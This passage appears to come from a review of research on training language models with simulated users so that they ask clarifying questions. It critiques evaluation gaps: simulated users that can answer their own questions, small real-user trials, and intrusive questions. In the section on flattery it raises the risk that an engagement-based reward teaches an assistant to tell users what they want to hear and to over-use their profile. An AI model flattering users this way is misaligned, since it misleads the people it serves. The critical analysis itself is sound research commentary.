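A simulated user may also be able to answer the questions it asks. After maths training, Chen and colleagues' model went from 19.8% to 25.6% on trivia questions with the small Llama model as the user, and to 45.5% with GPT-4o-mini, which can answer 81% of those questions by itself. Real people ask trivia questions because they don't know the answers, so the larger gain may reflect help that no real user could give.

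Making simulated users more realistic is difficult. In *Recon*, Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what eight people would say next, including two US Supreme Court justices and two Reddit users. Their method has a model propose reasons for each person's past statements, and keeps a reason only if another model can roughly work out the statement from it. If someone orders orange juice, "I like orange juice" is a better reason than "I was feeling thirsty", which would fit water equally well.

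Predictions based on these reasons were closer than those from a simpler method in 54.7% of comparisons, leaving out ties. That is a small advantage, and it doesn't measure how close either prediction was. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a reason can predict what someone says without being that person's real reason. A simulated tenant could therefore say plausible things about money for reasons that no real tenant has.

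A few of the studies tested models with real people. Wu and colleagues had 201 paid participants write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three versions of their model. Those with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the original and took 10.4% less time. This is the best evidence that training with a simulated user can help real users. Chen and colleagues had eight members of their research group compare models on school maths problems with a missing number, without knowing which model was which. They preferred the trained model 52% of the time and the original 20%. However, these evaluators were colleagues who knew that a number was missing, so they were not much like people who need advice.

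### Intrusive questions and flattery

None of these studies measured whether users found the questions intrusive. Questions about debts or eating disorders are more likely to offend than questions about the tone of a blog post. One participant in the writing study complained of having to repeat information to the trained model, which would be worse if the information were painful.

People may also disagree about what counts as a good question. Levy and colleagues found that two raters agreed 88% of the time on whether a question was about something the user had not mentioned, but only 68% of the time on which of two questions was better. A model trained on one person's idea of a good question could therefore annoy someone else.

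The risk of flattery is just as uncertain. CollabLLM's reward includes a rating for engagement, and an assistant can engage people by telling them what they want to hear. But one participant said the *original* model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", so a model that asks questions may flatter less. One comment is not enough to tell, and the study did not test for sycophancy.

Methods that draw attention to the user's profile seem riskier. Models given a profile already tend to add irrelevant details and side with the user's stated preferences. PA-CoT's judge gave credit for using the profile but had no separate score for misusing it. A better test would include both questions where the profile should change the advice and questions where it shouldn't.

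Nobody in these studies was seeking help with their own illness, debts or legal problems. The Veterans Affairs programme, by contrast, recorded real visits and tracked whether patients later went into hospital. A comparable trial of a model would give people with real problems either the trained or the untrained version, then check what they did and how it turned out.
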